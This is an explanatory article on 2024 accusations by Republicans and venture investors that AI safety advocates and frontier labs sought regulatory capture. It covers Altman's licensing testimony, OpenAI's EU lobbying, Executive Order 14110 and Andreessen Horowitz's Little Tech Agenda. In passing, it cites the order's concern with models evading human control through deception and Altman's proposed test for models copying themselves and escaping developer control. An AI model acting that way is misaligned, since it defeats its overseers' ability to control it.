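# Regulatory capture accusations against AI safety advocates in 2024 Republican rhetoric

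## What regulatory capture means and which AI rules were in dispute

In 2024 some Republican politicians and technology investors argued that warnings about dangerous AI served the largest AI companies. These critics said the companies wanted safety rules that were affordable for them but too expensive for their smaller rivals.

Regulatory capture happens when an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. JD Vance accused AI companies and safety advocates of this as a senator from Ohio, before he became vice president. Other Republican senators made versions of the charge, as did the venture capitalist David Sacks, later President Trump's adviser on AI, and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. The companies accused were those that train the most capable models, OpenAI above all. The advocates were the researchers, nonprofits and funders who want rules against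 severe harm from advanced AI. The two groups have different interests, though some people have worked in both, and the strength of the accusation depends heavily on whether the accusers were right to treat them as one.

### Where the idea comes from

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. He reasoned that an industry with friends in government would ask for rules rather than money because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it, while control over entry keeps them out. He noted that the federal airline regulator had not let in a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. Railroads had similarly used state rules against trucks. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad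 station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, and a retrospective in ProMarket criticizes his most famous line as overstated. Part of the article also fits the 2024 accusation poorly, because Stigler thought small firms carry more weight in politics than in the market. When the federal government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas worth 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest got 3.8 percent. So even on Stigler's account, a rule doesn't necessarily give the biggest company what it wants.

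The 2024 accusation relied on a narrower mechanism that Salop and Scheffman (1983) worked out in *Raising Rivals' Costs*. They modelled a market with one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. If a new rule raises every firm's costs but raises the small firms' costs most, the small firms cut output and the market price rises. The dominant firm gains if the price it can charge for its original output rises by more than its own average cost. It need not drive anyone out of business or sell at a temporary loss, unlike a firm that tries to ruin its rivals by cutting prices. A compulsory product standard might shut rivals out at almost no cost to the firm that wanted it.

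A rule can cost a large company money and still benefit it by raising its rivals' costs, so "the big companies would have to comply too" is a poor reply to the accusation of regulatory capture. A rule that exempts those rivals does not raise their costs, which is why so much of the AI dispute was about who each rule would cover.

Such rules seldom pass on self-interest alone. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), which Bruce Yandle wrote while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, uses the example of laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they think drinking is wrong, and this gives the laws a public justification. Bootleggers support them because they profit when their legal competitors close. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has applied this idea to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists. The advocates could fit that role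 and still be entirely honest. The claim that they work for the companies that would profit is a stronger charge and needs separate evidence.

### What would count as proof

Political scientists have grown wary of how easily people diagnose capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define it as a result or process in which regulation, "in law or application", moves consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They argue that anyone alleging capture should give an account of the public interest that evidence could refute, then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. The accuser should also show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

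By this standard, neither benefit nor motive is enough to prove capture. Companies also benefit from rules by accident or as a by-product of a good rule. On motive, Carpenter and Moss quote a P. D. James character who says that every death is suspicious "if one looked only at motive". They also discuss an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney told a railroad president that the new Interstate Commerce Commission could be made useful to the railroads. Scholars have cited the letter for decades as proof that the railroads captured the commission, but it shows only what one railroad lawyer expected to happen. Carpenter and Moss concede that such a strict test will miss some real cases, but they think mistaken findings of capture are far more common.

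Two of Carpenter and Moss's distinctions bear on AI. Under "weak" capture, an industry has bent a rule in its favour but the public is still better off than with no rule. Under "strong" capture, the public would do better to scrap the rule or replace it entirely. Someone who argues that there should be no rule because companies shaped it has skipped that comparison. Capture can also be "corrosive", when an industry gets rules weakened or removed, so an investor who lobbies against a safety rule can be as guilty of capture as a company that lobbies for one. Some later critics of the industry mean this kind of capture. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) counted 249 cases that fit known patterns of corporate capture in 100 articles about European AI legislation and international AI summits, though Carpenter and Moss set a much higher standard than fitting a pattern.

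In 2024, Congress had not created an AI regulator for anyone to capture. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, has suggested measuring the public interest by the statutes Congress has passed, but it had passed none for advanced AI either. The accusation was therefore a forecast about the design of future rules. That forecast had some basis. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists conditions that make capture more likely, including fast innovation, concentrated resources and a regulator who knows less than the companies do, and AI meets them all. But the rhetoric of 2024 often blurred the difference between predicting that a bill would lead to capture and finding that an agency had been captured.

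For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and think-tank experts, none of them then employed by a company that develops general-purpose models. Most did not think that the industry had captured American AI policy, although many worried about how much influence it had. The majority feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three brought up the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted it. One said that the developers had yet to make a commercial success of their products, and the other that barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. The sample was small and chosen partly for convenience, and the interviews cannot show what the companies privately wanted, but the responses differ considerably from the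 accusers' account. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of companies whose accusations of capture suit their own business, and cite Andreessen Horowitz as an example.

For any particular accusation, four questions bring the theory down to something one can check:

1. Did the accused ask for the rule?
2. Would the rule burden rivals more than the accused?
3. Was that the aim?
4. Did government follow the request?

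Testimony, lobbying records and bill texts usually show whether a company asked for a rule and whether government granted it. The burden on rivals depends on details such as exemptions and thresholds. Intent is the hardest to establish, and accusers tend to infer it from the burden, a shortcut that Carpenter and Moss warn against.

Answering yes to all four questions would still leave open whether the rule was good for the public. The economist Sam Peltzman, as described in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), points to the requirement that drug makers prove new medicines safe and effective. Large firms can afford this far more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank law of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but its compliance costs led many small banks to leave the business. This can happen even when everyone involved is sincere. Officials who fear a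 disaster may require many tests and audits, which a company with a large legal department will handle better than a company of twelve people.

The reverse mistake is to treat a warning as false because the person who gives it stands to profit. A bootlegger's income has no bearing on whether drinking ruins families. If OpenAI would gain from strict rules, that is a good reason to compare its warnings with the views of people who would not gain. Whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon depends on the biology and the model, not on who raises the question.

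### Who had what at stake

Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the most capable models, and in 2024 they mostly sold access to them without releasing the trained parameters. A lab has to change little to comply with a rule that requires what it already does. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want such rules so that competitors have to operate at the same level. Rules for the largest models, however, apply to the frontier labs first and often to no one else.

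The safety nonprofits have a stake in their cause and in the grants and influence that come with it, but they sell no models and gain no customers when a startup fails. Anyone who accuses them of being part of a commercial scheme has to point to some connection with AI companies, such as shared funders or staff.

Venture investors own parts of many young companies, so costs and delays for startups hurt them too. They also gain when startups can build on cheap models made by others. This gives them a financial motive to oppose AI rules, just as they accused the labs of having a financial motive to support them.

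Developers of open-weight models, which politicians usually call "open source", let anyone download and modify their models. Once the parameters are public, the developer cannot recall them or supervise what strangers do with them. In 2024 these developers included both the French startup Mistral and Meta, one of the largest companies in the world, so the contest between open and closed models was not simply between small firms and big ones. Open-weight developers were also active in politics. Two of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption for it in the European Union's AI Act.

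### The rules in dispute

**Licensing** requires companies to get government permission before building or releasing certain models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for something like it in May 2023. It comes closest of all the proposals to what Stigler described because it controls entry directly. Newcomers have to wait for approval while firms that already hold licences keep selling. How much this hurts startups depends on which models need a licence. If only the very largest do, a small company that adapts an existing model may never have to apply.

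**Reporting above a compute threshold** is a lighter duty. Developers must tell the government what they are doing if training a model takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations). At first, such a rule applies only to the frontier labs and a few other very large companies. The objection is that computing gets cheaper, so the same threshold may cover much smaller firms in a few years if nobody raises it.

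**Liability** rules make developers legally responsible for harm their models cause. A rich company is a more attractive target for a lawsuit, but it can also buy insurance and survive a defeat. Open-weight developers have more to worry about, since a court might hold them responsible for what a stranger did with a modified copy. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, set off a long dispute over this risk before the governor vetoed it.

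**Limits on open-weight models** could ban publishing certain parameters or impose a duty that only a closed developer can meet, such as keeping the power to shut down every copy. The commercial advantage to closed labs is clearest here, because free models compete with the access they sell. The losers would include Meta and startups that build on free models.

Opponents often rejected these proposals as a package. In June 2024, Adam Thierer testified to Congress for the R Street Institute and asked for a moratorium on new AI bureaucracies, licensing systems and liability schemes (*Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, 2024). But the four types of rule differ greatly in whom they burden, and evidence that licensing would protect OpenAI does little to show that a reporting duty would.

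### Executive Order 14110

The closest thing to a federal AI rule in 2024 was a reporting requirement in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Most of the order instructed government agencies, but one section used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defence, to reach private companies. It directed the Commerce Department to require regular reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023). The order defined these as broadly capable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as by helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception.

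A company had to report its training plans and how it protected them from sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who held the model's parameters, how securely they were held, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, these requirements covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second had to report those clusters too. At full theoretical speed, a cluster at that threshold would need about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations. Commerce was to update the thresholds regularly, which partly answers the worry that they would eventually cover small firms.

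The reporting section required only disclosure. A company did not need permission to train or release a model, and it could still publish the parameters. The order also stated a policy of protecting competition so that "small developers and entrepreneurs" could keep innovating, and it listed dominant firms' control of chips, computing power and data as a risk. The reporting threshold was consistent with these stated aims, which prove little by themselves.

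In September 2024 Commerce proposed a permanent version, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The department expected it to affect only a few "well-resourced technology companies", according to the law firm Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*. The department estimated that 15 companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the paperwork, which the trade association CCIA (2024) called a vast underestimate. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and signed a new one on frontier models in June 2026. The new order asks developers to voluntarily disclose certain models to the government before release, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that it does not require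 licensing.

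## OpenAI's 2023 call for licensing

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license the most capable AI models. This is the accusers' best evidence, because the head of the best-known AI company was asking, under oath, for government control over entry to his own market. Stigler thought this was what industries want most. David Sacks and his co-hosts criticized the hearing in detail on the All-In podcast, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a similar charge in an essay published in June.

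### What Altman proposed

Altman himself raised licensing in his opening statement, suggesting "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above some threshold of capability, according to Justin Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). Later John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three specific rules. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Altman wanted an agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also wanted safety standards, including tests that a model must pass before release, such as one for whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control. Outside experts would audit whether models met the standards.

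Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, another Republican, was the senator keenest on licensing, and he compared AI models to nuclear power plants. When he asked whether these tools should need a licence, Altman replied, "We've been calling for this." Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded AI companies, also supported creating an agency. Christina Montgomery, chief privacy and trust officer at IBM, a much older and larger company than OpenAI, was the only witness to oppose one. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI through existing agencies. That position also suited IBM, which sells AI to businesses and had no consumer chatbot to protect.

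The senators also saw the danger of capture. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and proposed letting people sue AI companies instead. Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chairman, warned of rules that help "the big guys to get bigger". When Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked what could go wrong with an agency, Altman himself mentioned a burden that a company like OpenAI could handle "but a smaller one couldn't". Marcus then used the term "regulatory capture" for rules that keep small companies out but achieve little else.

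### Who would have needed a licence

Altman said repeatedly that he did not want to slow down startups, open-source projects or independent researchers. He told Welch that the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He also told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that licensing was meant for systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), not for what models could do at the time.

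Six days after the hearing, Altman and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, put the exemption in writing. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the most powerful systems, require audits and restrict their release. It exempted companies and open-source projects below "a significant capability threshold" from such regulation, including "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". In *Questions for the Record* (2023), his written answers to senators that June, Altman again limited licensing to future models more capable than those already shown to be safe. He said that how to avoid unduly burdening smaller firms was an open question.

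These exemptions seriously weaken the accusation, since a rule doesn't raise costs for the small rivals it exempts. But their effect depended heavily on the threshold, which Altman left vague. He told Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, that the easiest measure was the computing power used in training, though he preferred a list of capabilities. Pressed for examples, he named the ability to help create new biological agents, which would probably cover few models, and the ability to "persuade, manipulate, influence a person's behavior", which could cover many, including a small company's chatbot. He also said the compute threshold might have to come down as algorithms became more efficient. That makes sense if the aim is to cover dangerous models, but it would extend licensing to cheaper training runs, and so to smaller companies.

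The exemption would also have stopped protecting startups just as they became serious competitors. A new company could have matched GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, without a licence, but it would have needed one to keep up with OpenAI's later models.

Open-weight developers at the frontier, especially Meta, had the most to fear. Altman suggested in his written answers that licensees might have to adopt "state-of-the-art security and deployment safeguards". Unlike a closed lab, a developer that publishes its parameters cannot do this, so a strict version of the condition would have effectively banned open release above the threshold. Altman never asked for such a ban, and he praised open-source work warmly, but his remarks about sparing it applied to less capable models.

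Licensing would have required less new work from OpenAI than from a newcomer. OpenAI's written answers describe outside testers, evaluations of dangerous capabilities and an internal safety board that reviewed the most novel models, and Altman testified that the company had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before release. It is doubtful how much this advantage mattered, since a firm that can pay for a frontier training run can usually also pay for a testing team. The delay while an agency considers an application may be a larger burden than the testing.

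When Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about corporate concentration, Altman said that having few companies at the leading edge had both benefits and dangers. One benefit, he said, was that the government would have fewer companies to watch. Critics who accuse him of seeking regulatory capture can reasonably quote that answer. But when Booker returned to the subject later in the hearing, Altman attributed the small number to the resources needed to train such models and called for "incredible scrutiny" of OpenAI and its competitors.

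### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

While Altman was publicly calling for regulation, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied for weaker rules in Europe. Billy Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (June 2023) drew on documents the magazine had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests.

The EU's AI Act, then still a draft, put certain systems in a "high risk" category with strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. In June 2022 three OpenAI employees met Commission officials and expressed concern that general-purpose systems would be put in this category by default. In September the company followed up with a seven-page white paper, in which it argued that GPT-3, an earlier model, was not high-risk "by itself", although people could use it in high-risk ways.

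OpenAI asked for several specific changes:

- It wanted lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if it generated text or images that people could mistake for human work.
- It wanted exceptions for some uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions for a person to review.
- It wanted developers to be able to update a system for safety reasons without first going through a long official assessment.

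The text that the European Parliament approved on June 14, 2023 left out the amendment OpenAI disliked. It also included an exemption that, according to Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now, "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". It gave makers of large general-purpose models a separate, shorter list of duties, an approach OpenAI told Time it had supported. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, another advocacy group. OpenAI replied that it had commented at the request of policymakers and supported the EU's goal of safe AI. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, and Google had lobbied in the same direction, so it isn't clear from the documents how much OpenAI influenced the result. The text still had to go through a final round of negotiations.

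This is good evidence of what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which an industry gets rules weakened. A company asked for lighter duties, and lawmakers adopted much of what it wanted. It is less clear whether this harmed the public, since a tool that drafts job descriptions for a manager to check may not need the Act's strictest rules.

The same evidence counts against the 2024 accusation by Republicans and investors that AI companies wanted heavy rules to crush small competitors. Classing every general-purpose model as high-risk would have imposed compliance costs that a large company could carry more easily than a small one, yet OpenAI opposed it. Leufer's main complaint is even stronger evidence against the accusation. In his reading, OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but refused as soon as anyone proposed to make them the legal minimum for everybody, although a company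 trying to raise its rivals' costs should have welcomed such a requirement.

A more defensible version of the charge is that OpenAI wanted someone else to bear the costs. Google and Microsoft argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that use AI for high-risk purposes, which are often smaller than the companies that build general-purpose models. OpenAI's argument about GPT-3 supported the same position. But those smaller companies are mostly OpenAI's customers, and a rule that makes its product more expensive to use doesn't obviously help OpenAI.

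OpenAI's two positions are also easier to reconcile than Time's headline suggests. The white paper came before ChatGPT, and eight months before the Senate hearing. In both Europe and Washington, the company wanted light rules for existing models, and in Washington it also called for strict rules for models that did not exist yet. That view is coherent for someone who thinks the danger lies mostly in future models, and convenient for a company selling existing ones. In May 2023, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, then said it had no plans to leave.

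### The quarrel among scientists

By the autumn of 2023, prominent AI researchers were making the accusation too. Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source and were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". LinuxInsider's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* quotes him calling this fear "a weapon for lobbyists" who wanted laws that would badly damage the open-source community. In Business Insider's summary, Ng alleged that Big Tech was lying about some risks to shut down competition. His remarks appeared the same week President Biden signed Executive Order 14110.

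Ng had co-founded the research team Google Brain, served as chief scientist of the AI group at Baidu, the Chinese search company, and taught Altman at Stanford, as SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) recounts. He had also co-founded the education companies Coursera and DeepLearning.AI, and ran AI Fund, which builds and finances startups. Businesses like these benefit from cheap, freely available models.

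In posts on X in October 2023, Yann LeCun accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of lobbying to capture the regulation of AI. LeCun had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks. He was also then chief AI scientist at Meta. Meta's strategy relied on open-weight models, and it stood to lose more than almost any other company from limits on them, so LeCun's interest was as clear as Altman's.

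Hassabis, who ran one of the accused labs, told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. His denial is weak evidence, since he would have made it whether or not the charge was true. Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun, had a better answer to Ng. He had left Google that spring to speak freely about the danger, which makes little sense if the danger was a story that Google found useful. Hinton's departure is evidence that belief in the risk was not a corporate invention, but it doesn't explain why companies that shared the belief, or professed to, lobbied as they did.

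Ng's explanation also fits Big Tech's behaviour poorly. If fear of extinction was a tool for protecting the largest companies, their chief executives should have been spreading it. Altman did sign a public statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mostly dismissed the idea in an interview with WIRED the next month, and most of his peers at the biggest technology companies talked about AI's benefits.

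Some safety advocates, meanwhile, accused the industry of obstructing regulation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has warned about advanced AI for years, argued in September 2023 that Big Tech had held up regulation for so long that officials were "running around like headless chickens", as Chloe Taylor reported in *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree* (2023). Russell wanted strict rules, and his criticism of the companies is hard to reconcile with the claim that advocates like him are a front for the labs.

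### Altman's change of position

OpenAI later stopped asking for licences. In 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047, which required no licence. On May 8, 2025, Altman testified to Congress for the first time since the 2023 hearing, before a Senate Commerce Committee that Fortune (2025) described as "largely friendly and deferential". The hearing was about competition with China, and he stressed that ill-considered regulation must not slow American AI. When the chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, asked about a European-style system in which government approves AI in advance, Altman said it would be "disastrous".

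Altman had already raised the concern about China in 2023, when he told Welch that an agency might slow American industry and let China or another country move faster. At the time he treated this as a risk to manage while building a licensing system. Two years later he was arguing against prior approval altogether. The two positions are hard to reconcile, because a licence that a company must hold, with tests that a model must pass before release, is a form of prior approval.

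By the summer of 2026 Altman was discussing tools to pace the development of AI, an idea that also has a precedent in his 2023 statements. At the Senate hearing he rejected a six-month pause on training models beyond GPT-4, which Marcus and thousands of others had called for in an open letter. He preferred safety standards and audits to what he called a "calendar clock pause", though he expected developers would sometimes need to stop when they found something they did not understand. Yet OpenAI's post the following week suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grow each year, backed by a new organization.

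Pacing of that kind raises a different worry about competition than licensing does. In most industries, an agreement between the leading firms to hold back improvements to their products would look like a cartel. If the agreement bound only the leaders, it could also let smaller firms catch up. Which effect mattered more would depend on who set the pace and whether new entrants had to follow it.

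### The four questions

OpenAI plainly asked for the rule. Altman proposed licensing in his opening statement, repeated it under questioning and confirmed it in writing.

It is unclear whether licensing would have burdened OpenAI's rivals more than OpenAI itself. As Altman described it, a licence would have applied first to OpenAI and a few companies of similar strength, and most startups would never have needed one. The likely losers were Meta, if it wanted to keep publishing its best models, and any young company trying to build frontier models. Nobody had specified a threshold for requiring a licence, and a low one would have made the accusation of regulatory capture much stronger.

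Altman testified that he held no equity in OpenAI, but this says little about the aim of licensing, because a chief executive has other reasons to want a company to win. The European documents show OpenAI trying to reduce its own regulatory burden, with no sign that it wanted to increase anyone else's. Altman's later reversal on licensing is harder to interpret than either side tends to admit. Whether the aim was to keep out competitors or to control dangerous models, OpenAI had more reason to want licensing in 2025, because it had more competitors and models had moved closer to the capabilities Altman had described. He may have changed his mind, or he may have adjusted to a Congress and a president who disliked the idea. Either way, OpenAI does not seem to have been determined to get licensing.

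Congress did not create the licensing agency OpenAI had requested, and Biden's executive order required companies to file reports but not to get permission. European lawmakers gave OpenAI much of what it wanted, but it had asked them for lighter rules.

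## Andreessen Horowitz and the Little Tech Agenda

On June 6, 2023, three weeks after Altman asked the Senate for licensing, Marc Andreessen published an essay accusing unnamed chief executives of exploiting the fear of AI to escape competition. In July 2024 Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (often called a16z), made the accusation part of a political programme, the Little Tech Agenda. From 2025 they provided much of the money for the largest AI campaign fund in American politics. The fund's other main donors were the president of OpenAI and his wife, which is evidence against the view that OpenAI and the startups' investors were on opposite sides.

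### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, applied Yandle's story of the Baptists and the bootleggers to AI. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI could destroy humanity: "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it." His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of approved AI vendors, safe from startups and open source. He argued that the bootleggers usually win because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive.

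Up to this point Andreessen was using Yandle's theory in its usual form, in which the Baptists are sincere. But he also claimed that some of the Baptists were really bootleggers, because universities, think tanks and activist groups paid them to attack AI. Yandle used "bootlegger" for someone who profits when competitors are closed, and a researcher on a grant may gain from public alarm but not in that way. By Andreessen's looser standard, anyone who earns a salary by arguing about AI policy is a bootlegger, including the people his own firm employs to do it.

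The passage names no organisation, but it links to Stanford University, the Brookings Institution and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, among others. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, followed the Stanford link and found researchers who had reported many benefits of AI along with some causes for concern. He thought it dishonest to describe them as people paid to attack AI.

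Andreessen also suggested that people who build AI and warn about it are claiming importance for their own work. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he called the AI risk movement a cult whose wealthy donors had until recently included Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Greed, vanity and fanaticism could each motivate some people, but they are different accusations and can conflict. A fanatic who wants every AI company closed would be an unreliable partner for a chief executive who wants a cartel. Andreessen offered little evidence about which motive applied to whom.

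Andreessen wrote that attacking motives was not enough and that the arguments deserved an answer. He answered the fear of extinction by saying that AI is code, which has no goals and will not come alive "any more than your toaster will". This doesn't address the fear very well, because a program can pursue a harmful objective without being alive. He accepted that AI would help criminals and terrorists, but thought existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI could deal with them without new laws.

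Andreessen's main evidence that bootleggers win was the Dodd-Frank Act. He argued that Congress meant it to tame the banks that were "too big to fail", and that the same banks had since become much larger. Their growth after the law passed doesn't show whether they wanted it, or whether they would have grown just as much without it.

Andreessen repeated the charge on a podcast that July. Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’*, quotes him as saying that big companies "want a government-protected cartel", in which an AI business would need "fleets of lawyers" to operate, and reports his claim that they also wanted protection from open source. When Confino asked which companies he meant, a spokesperson for the firm declined to give examples. Without names, the charge is hard to test. OpenAI is the obvious candidate, given Altman's Senate testimony, and Andreessen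 was right that it is unusual for an industry to welcome regulators. But OpenAI had already lobbied for lighter duties in Brussels.

Andreessen had invested early in Facebook and still sat on the board of its parent, Meta, one of the biggest technology companies. Meta had its own reasons to oppose limits on open-weight models. The plan at the end of his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* would let big AI companies build "as fast and aggressively as they can", so long as the government did not shield them from competition.

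### The agenda of July 2024

Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, published on July 5, define Little Tech as technology startups, as opposed to Big Tech incumbents. They argue that dominant companies, all of which were once startups, try to "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by obtaining laws that newcomers cannot satisfy. The result, they argue, is a government-enforced monopoly or cartel. They say startups lose these fights partly because they don't show up in Washington the way big companies do. The firm would therefore support politicians who supported startups and oppose those who opposed them, regardless of their party or their views on other issues.

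This is close to Stigler's theory, but adds that the company seeking protection was once the newcomer. As evidence, the founders cite slow productivity growth since the 1970s and the rising cost of education, health care and housing. Those may be good examples of regulatory capture, but none of them concerns AI. The agenda includes no case of an AI company requesting or obtaining a rule.

"The Little Tech Agenda" lists six grievances, and only the second is directly about AI regulation. The first is that officials had allowed agencies to use investigations, prosecutions and threats against new industries such as blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies. The second is that agencies were being "green lit in real time" to do the same to AI. The other four are about pressure on banks to drop certain startups, blocked acquisitions, government purchasing that favours incumbents, and a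 proposed tax on unrealised capital gains.

In their line on AI, Andreessen and Horowitz accuse government agencies of bullying startups. They don't mention licensing or compute thresholds there, or accuse OpenAI or anyone else of asking for the bullying. They mention no AI safety group anywhere in the document. They offered a general theory about incumbents, which a reader had to combine with the 2023 essay, or with the firm's summer 2024 campaign against California's SB 1047, to get the full accusation that safety advocates were helping large AI companies crush small ones.

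The founders didn't say which agencies they meant. Executive Order 14110 had assigned AI work to many agencies, but its reporting duty covered only models far larger than a typical startup could train. Karpf (2024), who studies digital politics at George Washington University, suggests in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* that they had the Federal Trade Commission in mind. He points to a memo from the previous month in which the agency warned AI companies not to misrepresent what their products could do. If he is right, the firm was partly resisting enforcement of rules against deceiving customers. Those rules apply to companies of every size and have little to do with extinction or the ambitions of frontier labs.

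The claim that startups had no voice in Washington also needs qualifying, because the firm speaking for Little Tech was already one of the larger spenders in the election. According to Karpf, it had put nearly $50 million into political action committees since December 2023, when Horowitz announced it would start donating to candidates. Most of the money went to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's committee, which spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman from California. A small company without such an investor may well go unheard, however.

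An investor's interests can also differ from those of the startups it speaks for. The clearest example is the complaint about blocked acquisitions. When a large company buys a startup, the investors get their money back, but the market loses a possible competitor. Supporters of easier acquisitions can reasonably argue that people may be more willing to fund a new company if they expect to be able to sell it, but a policy that helps Google or Microsoft buy future rivals does not obviously oppose Big Tech.

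### The founders' support for Trump

In *Trump Vs. Biden*, a podcast episode released eleven days after the agenda, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) compared the two candidates' policies on startups and announced that they would support Trump. The same day, *Andreessen Horowitz founders the latest to stake Trump* (Chapman and Allison, 2024) reported that both men planned to donate a significant amount to his campaign.

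Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024) lists their three main reasons as taxes, AI and the blockchain. The most important was the tax. Biden's Treasury had proposed a 25 percent annual tax on unrealised capital gains, the increase in value of assets the owner has not yet sold. Andreessen called this "the final straw" and said that it had "tipped me hard on top of everything else". Startup shares may be worth a great deal on paper for years before anyone can sell them, so their owner could owe the tax without having the cash to pay it. This is a serious objection, and venture capitalists have an unusually large personal stake in the tax, but the objection is unrelated to AI safety.

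The complaint about cryptocurrency is also separate, because it concerned how regulators treated an industry in which a16z had invested heavily, and no AI company stood to gain from that treatment. Only the argument about AI could involve capture by AI companies. In that argument, Andreessen has alleged that Biden officials wanted to allow only two or three AI companies to exist.

Andreessen might have supported Trump over the tax alone, and Karpf thinks many technology investors simply disliked answering to a competent regulator, the Federal Trade Commission under Lina Khan. The endorsement therefore can't be treated as a verdict on AI regulation. It mattered more because it gave the accusation of regulatory capture, which had been circulating among investors and computer scientists, the backing of two wealthy supporters of the Republican candidate. They presented it alongside their grievances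 about crypto and taxes.

### Little Tech and Big Tech

The firm's investments range from small companies to large ones. TIME, citing The Information, reports that a16z backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023. In December 2023 it led a funding round for Mistral. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, listed the firm among the investors in a $6 billion round in May 2024. a16z has also invested in OpenAI.

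It isn't clear where these companies belong under the agenda's own definition. In 2024 OpenAI qualified as a technology startup, since it was private, less than nine years old and backed by venture investors, but it was also the leading incumbent in its market. Meta was clearly Big Tech, but it shared many startups' interest in open-weight models. "Little" and "big" are therefore a poor guide to who would gain or lose from a particular AI rule.

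The investments also make the firm's motives harder to judge. A rule that protected OpenAI and xAI from competition would raise the value of a16z's shares in them and reduce the value of its shares in their would-be rivals. By opposing such rules, the firm opposed protection for companies it partly owned. This could suggest that it was sincere, or that it expected its smaller holdings to lose more than its larger ones gained. The large AI companies may not have wanted the rules either, in which case the firm faced no conflict and the accusation of regulatory capture is much weaker.

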